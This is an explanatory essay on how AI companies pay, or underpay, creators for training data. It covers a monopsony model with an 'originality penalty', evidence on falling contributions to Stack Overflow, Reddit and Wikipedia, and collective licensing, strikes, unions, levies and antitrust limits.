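A creator's own error shrinks as she puts in more effort. The shared error is one that many creators make, such as a fashionable mistake or a common prejudice, and β measures how much of it her work contains. Original creators have a β near zero. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, combines everyone's work, and earns more when its answers are more precise.

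If the law lets the company take work for free, it pays nothing, so creators make no effort. The result is this extreme because payment is the creators' only reward in the economic model. Readers, employers and pleasure in writing also motivate real creators, so free use weakens their incentive to create only if AI products reduce those rewards too, as they did for the court reporter.

Strict copyright forces the company to pay, but because it is the only buyer, it still pays too little. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort is worth $100 to the company. Each unit costs her more than the last, so she supplies five units at $50 each and ten at $100 each.

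| | Units | Payment | Her costs | Her gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets the price at $50 | 5 | $250 | $125 | $125 | $250 |
| Price equals the full $100 value | 10 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| An intermediary negotiates | 10 | $750 | $500 | $250 | $250 |

At $60 the company would get six units, but it would have to pay the higher price for all of them, and its gain would fall to $240. It therefore offers $50 and gets half the amount of effort that would maximize the two gains combined.

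Creators whose work resembles everyone else's cut their effort less than original creators do. Buying one more unit costs the company twice what producing it costs the creator, because the company must also pay more for all her other units. Each unit from an original creator is worth the same however many she supplies, so the company stops at half the best amount. In a large market of similar creators, the value of another unit is proportional to 1 ÷ (effort)². If x is effort as a share of the best amount, the company stops buying when 1/x² = 2x, so x is about 0.79.

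Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. Under the best arrangement, original creators would put in much more effort, and the company's low offers leave them further below that level. The term doesn't mean that they earn less per unit than other creators.

In a second version of the model, which runs over time, the company pays everyone the same price. Creators who imitate others rely more on AI tools as those tools improve, so they share more of the same errors. The price then falls too low to keep original creators, who have other ways to earn a living. Once the original creators leave, even unlimited work from imitators can't raise the AI's precision above a fixed limit, because the imitators' shared errors don't average out.

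Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators. It would set the price per unit at the full value of the last unit, so that creators put in the best amount of effort. It would then use fixed payments to divide the gains. In the last row of the table, the company pays $1,000 for ten units and gets $250 back. The company gains as much as it did when it set the price, and the creator gains twice as much as it did then. The even split assumes equal bargaining power.

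### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption of a single buyer matters most. If several developers compete for the same surgeon's time, they bid her pay up towards the full value of her work. Developers do compete for commissioned work, so underpayment is more likely where one company controls something creators need. For example, publishers can't keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without also leaving its search results, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026).

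The ceiling on precision also depends on the company paying all creators the same price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the company could pay them more than imitators. Developers already pay different rates for commissioned work, and some specialists earn many times what generalists do. Varying the price is harder when developers buy millions of web pages at once.

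The model is weakest on synthetic data, because the company in the model cannot generate any. AI-written material enters only through people who copy an AI's mistakes. But a proof checker rejects a false proof however many people believe it, and an experiment can correct a shared error. Dai and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that uncertainty about shared errors grows in proportion to the AI's precision. A better AI might instead correct some common mistakes.

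The originality penalty doesn't depend on these assumptions about synthetic data. Even if a company could generate unlimited imitations at no cost, an original creator's work would add as much as before, and she would still put in only half the optimal effort when selling to a single buyer. Her position would worsen only if AI could produce substitutes for her work, as it now can for some mathematics.

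The proposed intermediary would need to know every creator's costs, originality and alternatives, so Dai and colleagues describe it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

### Have people stopped contributing?

The supply of human work has fallen most clearly on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Posting had already been falling for years, but at the earlier rate the site would have lost only about 3,500 weekly posts in six months.

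One study compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who could not officially use ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow's activity was 25% lower after six months and 15% lower on average over the whole period. Experts and beginners both posted less, and readers' votes on posts hardly changed, so the site lost good material as well as bad.

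This comparison can't rule out causes that mainly affected Stack Overflow, such as layoffs in the American technology industry that winter. But posting fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, as we would expect if people were asking ChatGPT instead.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which questions disappeared over the next three years. They had a model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% by late 2025, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions would still have fallen if the total fell by more than 72%.

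Basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects that already had many questions. Losing them probably does AI developers little harm, because models can already answer them. Programmers still asked in public about new tools. For example, the share of Python tags that referred to OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold, though from a tiny base.

Many of the missing questions have presumably moved into private chats. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the chatbot's owner can learn from these conversations, but its competitors can't. A private chat also lacks the expert reply that a public question might have attracted, unless the user comes back to explain what worked.

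Reddit's advice communities show no such decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

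Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

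This is a good reason to distrust studies without a suitable comparison group. It doesn't explain why the decline at Stack Overflow suddenly became much faster. The main Reddit comparison also ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot.

The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write its own versions of popular, recently created articles. Wikipedia articles that resembled the AI's versions lost views relative to the others after ChatGPT's release, but there was only weak evidence that they also lost edits. Part of the difference came from increased activity on the other articles. The main comparison covered articles at most six months old, so those read after ChatGPT's release were newer than GPT-3.5's training data. The AI could replace them only where its training data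 already covered the subject.

In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) studied twelve language editions and found a significant fall in page views only in Swedish. The number of editors did not change significantly in most languages, although edits fell in some.

So ChatGPT probably reduced public contributions in the subject it was best at, but there is little evidence of a general decline. All these sites rely on volunteers, who may keep writing for company or recognition, whereas a newspaper that loses its income can't keep paying its reporters.

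### Why it is hard to stay together

Creators can try to change these incentives by bargaining as a group. Vincent replied to Zuckerberg that people may overestimate what their work is worth when they bargain alone but underestimate it when they bargain together. He compared this to wages, which depend on collective bargaining as well as individual merit, and noted that joining a group online can take one click.

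Leaving the group is just as easy, and a successful strike makes it more tempting. In the earlier example of a million interchangeable creators, the developer loses $2.06 billion if 900,000 of them withdraw. Even if the strikers won all of that as payment, each would get $2,285. But with so little material left, one returning creator's work would be worth about $7,900 to the developer, up from $1,000 before the strike. The developer can therefore offer any one striker more than she would get by staying in the group.

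A large share of creators would also have to withdraw before the developer lost much:

| Loss in the AI model's value | Share of creators who must withdraw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |

A developer could detect a 1% drop in a model's test score. If leaving out the works lowered the score from 80% to 79.2%, and scores normally varied by 0.3 points between training runs, three runs with the works and three without would probably reveal the difference. The developer might not pay much to avoid such a drop, however.

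The table assumes that creators can take back what they have already published. If the developer keeps its copies, a strike only stops new work. Suppose creators normally add new work equal to a tenth of the original collection each year. If they all stopped, the AI model would be worth only 0.9% less after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 4% less after five. This calculation treats new work as interchangeable with old, so it understates the bargaining power of people who report new facts.

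Synthetic text weakens strikes further. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, rewriting a collection of web pages helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. At that rate, a developer that had never used rewriting could lose almost a third of its human text, rewrite the rest, and train an equally good model.

*Data Leverage* (2020), which sets out ways for the public to put pressure on technology companies, suggests that strikes aimed at particular data can have a disproportionate effect. For example, the 100 surgeons who wrote the only accounts of a rare operation can find one another, notice if someone leaves, and withhold knowledge of new cases that the developer can't get elsewhere.

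Such people also have reason to leave a larger group that pays everyone equally. Together, the surgeons can bargain over $50 million, or $500,000 each, far more than they would get from an equal share of a general fund. Paying creators by Shapley value would reward the surgeons for what they add. Dai and colleagues propose a version that measures each creator's contribution as everyone's effort increases together from zero.

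*A Human-Centric Framework* argues that reliable valuations could make bargaining easier, but would not remove the difference in power if developers can manage without a licence. A formula for dividing money doesn't oblige a developer to pay the amounts it produces. In the million-creator example, each person's Shapley value is $10,000, but the developer would rather lose one creator's work than pay more than $1,000 for it.

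### Blocking, billing and licensing

Website owners can ask AI companies not to send crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, or can block the crawlers. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that companies can still get publishers' material quickly with free credits from scraping services, while negotiating permission takes much longer. Some publishers have therefore added terms to their websites that allow copying only for search. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that these publishers plan to bill AI companies and sue those that don't pay.

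The RSL standard, whose first full version came out in December 2025, lets a website state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. According to RSL Standard, a publisher can charge each time a crawler takes a page or each time an AI system uses its content in an answer. These terms are useful only if someone enforces them, and Digiday reported that AI companies had yet to comply.

The group behind RSL also offers collective licensing. One of its representatives told WAN-IFRA (2026), an association of news publishers, that an AI company could make one deal instead of 100,000. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the group became the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer is Yahoo, for an AI search product called Scout.

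Yahoo pays one fee, which rises with revenue, for access to content from all the collective's members (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective would not reveal the amount. Each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Scout uses and whether Scout credits it, according to an excerpt from the same article in Deck (2026).

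Yahoo was already among RSL's supporters, so its agreement doesn't show that the collective can get a reluctant developer to negotiate. The agreement also covers content that Scout uses in answers, which publishers can cut off more easily than text already used to train a model. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could give publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. No developer is known to have agreed to that share.

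Another coalition, SPUR, has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including The New York Times and the BBC. It has published a standard way for AI systems to record their use of articles. Such records could help publishers divide payments or support a claim, but only if AI companies agree to keep them or a court orders them to.

### Unions, levies and competition law

Unions have achieved more, but mostly by bargaining with employers. Le Monde's journalists won their 25% share of its AI revenue from the newspaper, which depends on them for new articles. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, AI-generated text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). In both cases the workers could threaten to stop working, which is a stronger threat than withdrawing articles that developers have already copied.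 Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe unions for people who supply data as still at an early stage.

Without such a union, a better deal for publishers may do little for writers. Rijo (2026) describes two alternatives in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. A levy on AI could pay creators without a separate licence for each work, and a residual right could let authors collect payment even after signing over their copyright. A levy wouldn't depend on creators staying together, but somebody would have to set the rate. Dai and colleagues note that setting a rate is easier while people still buy the content for other reasons, because those sales provide a price to compare with. It would become harder if AI training were the main use.

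Competition law limits what creators can do together. In the United States, employees can generally bargain through a union, but independent businesses, including newspapers and most freelance writers, may break antitrust law if they fix a price or jointly refuse to sell. Dai and colleagues think an intermediary like the one they propose would probably need an exemption from Congress, as similar schemes in copyright law generally have.

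The Internet Licensing Collective also lets members sell their work separately. This probably makes the collective easier to defend in court, since a buyer who dislikes the group's price can approach each publisher directly. But an AI developer can also make deals with only the few publishers it most wants, leaving the other members with little bargaining power.
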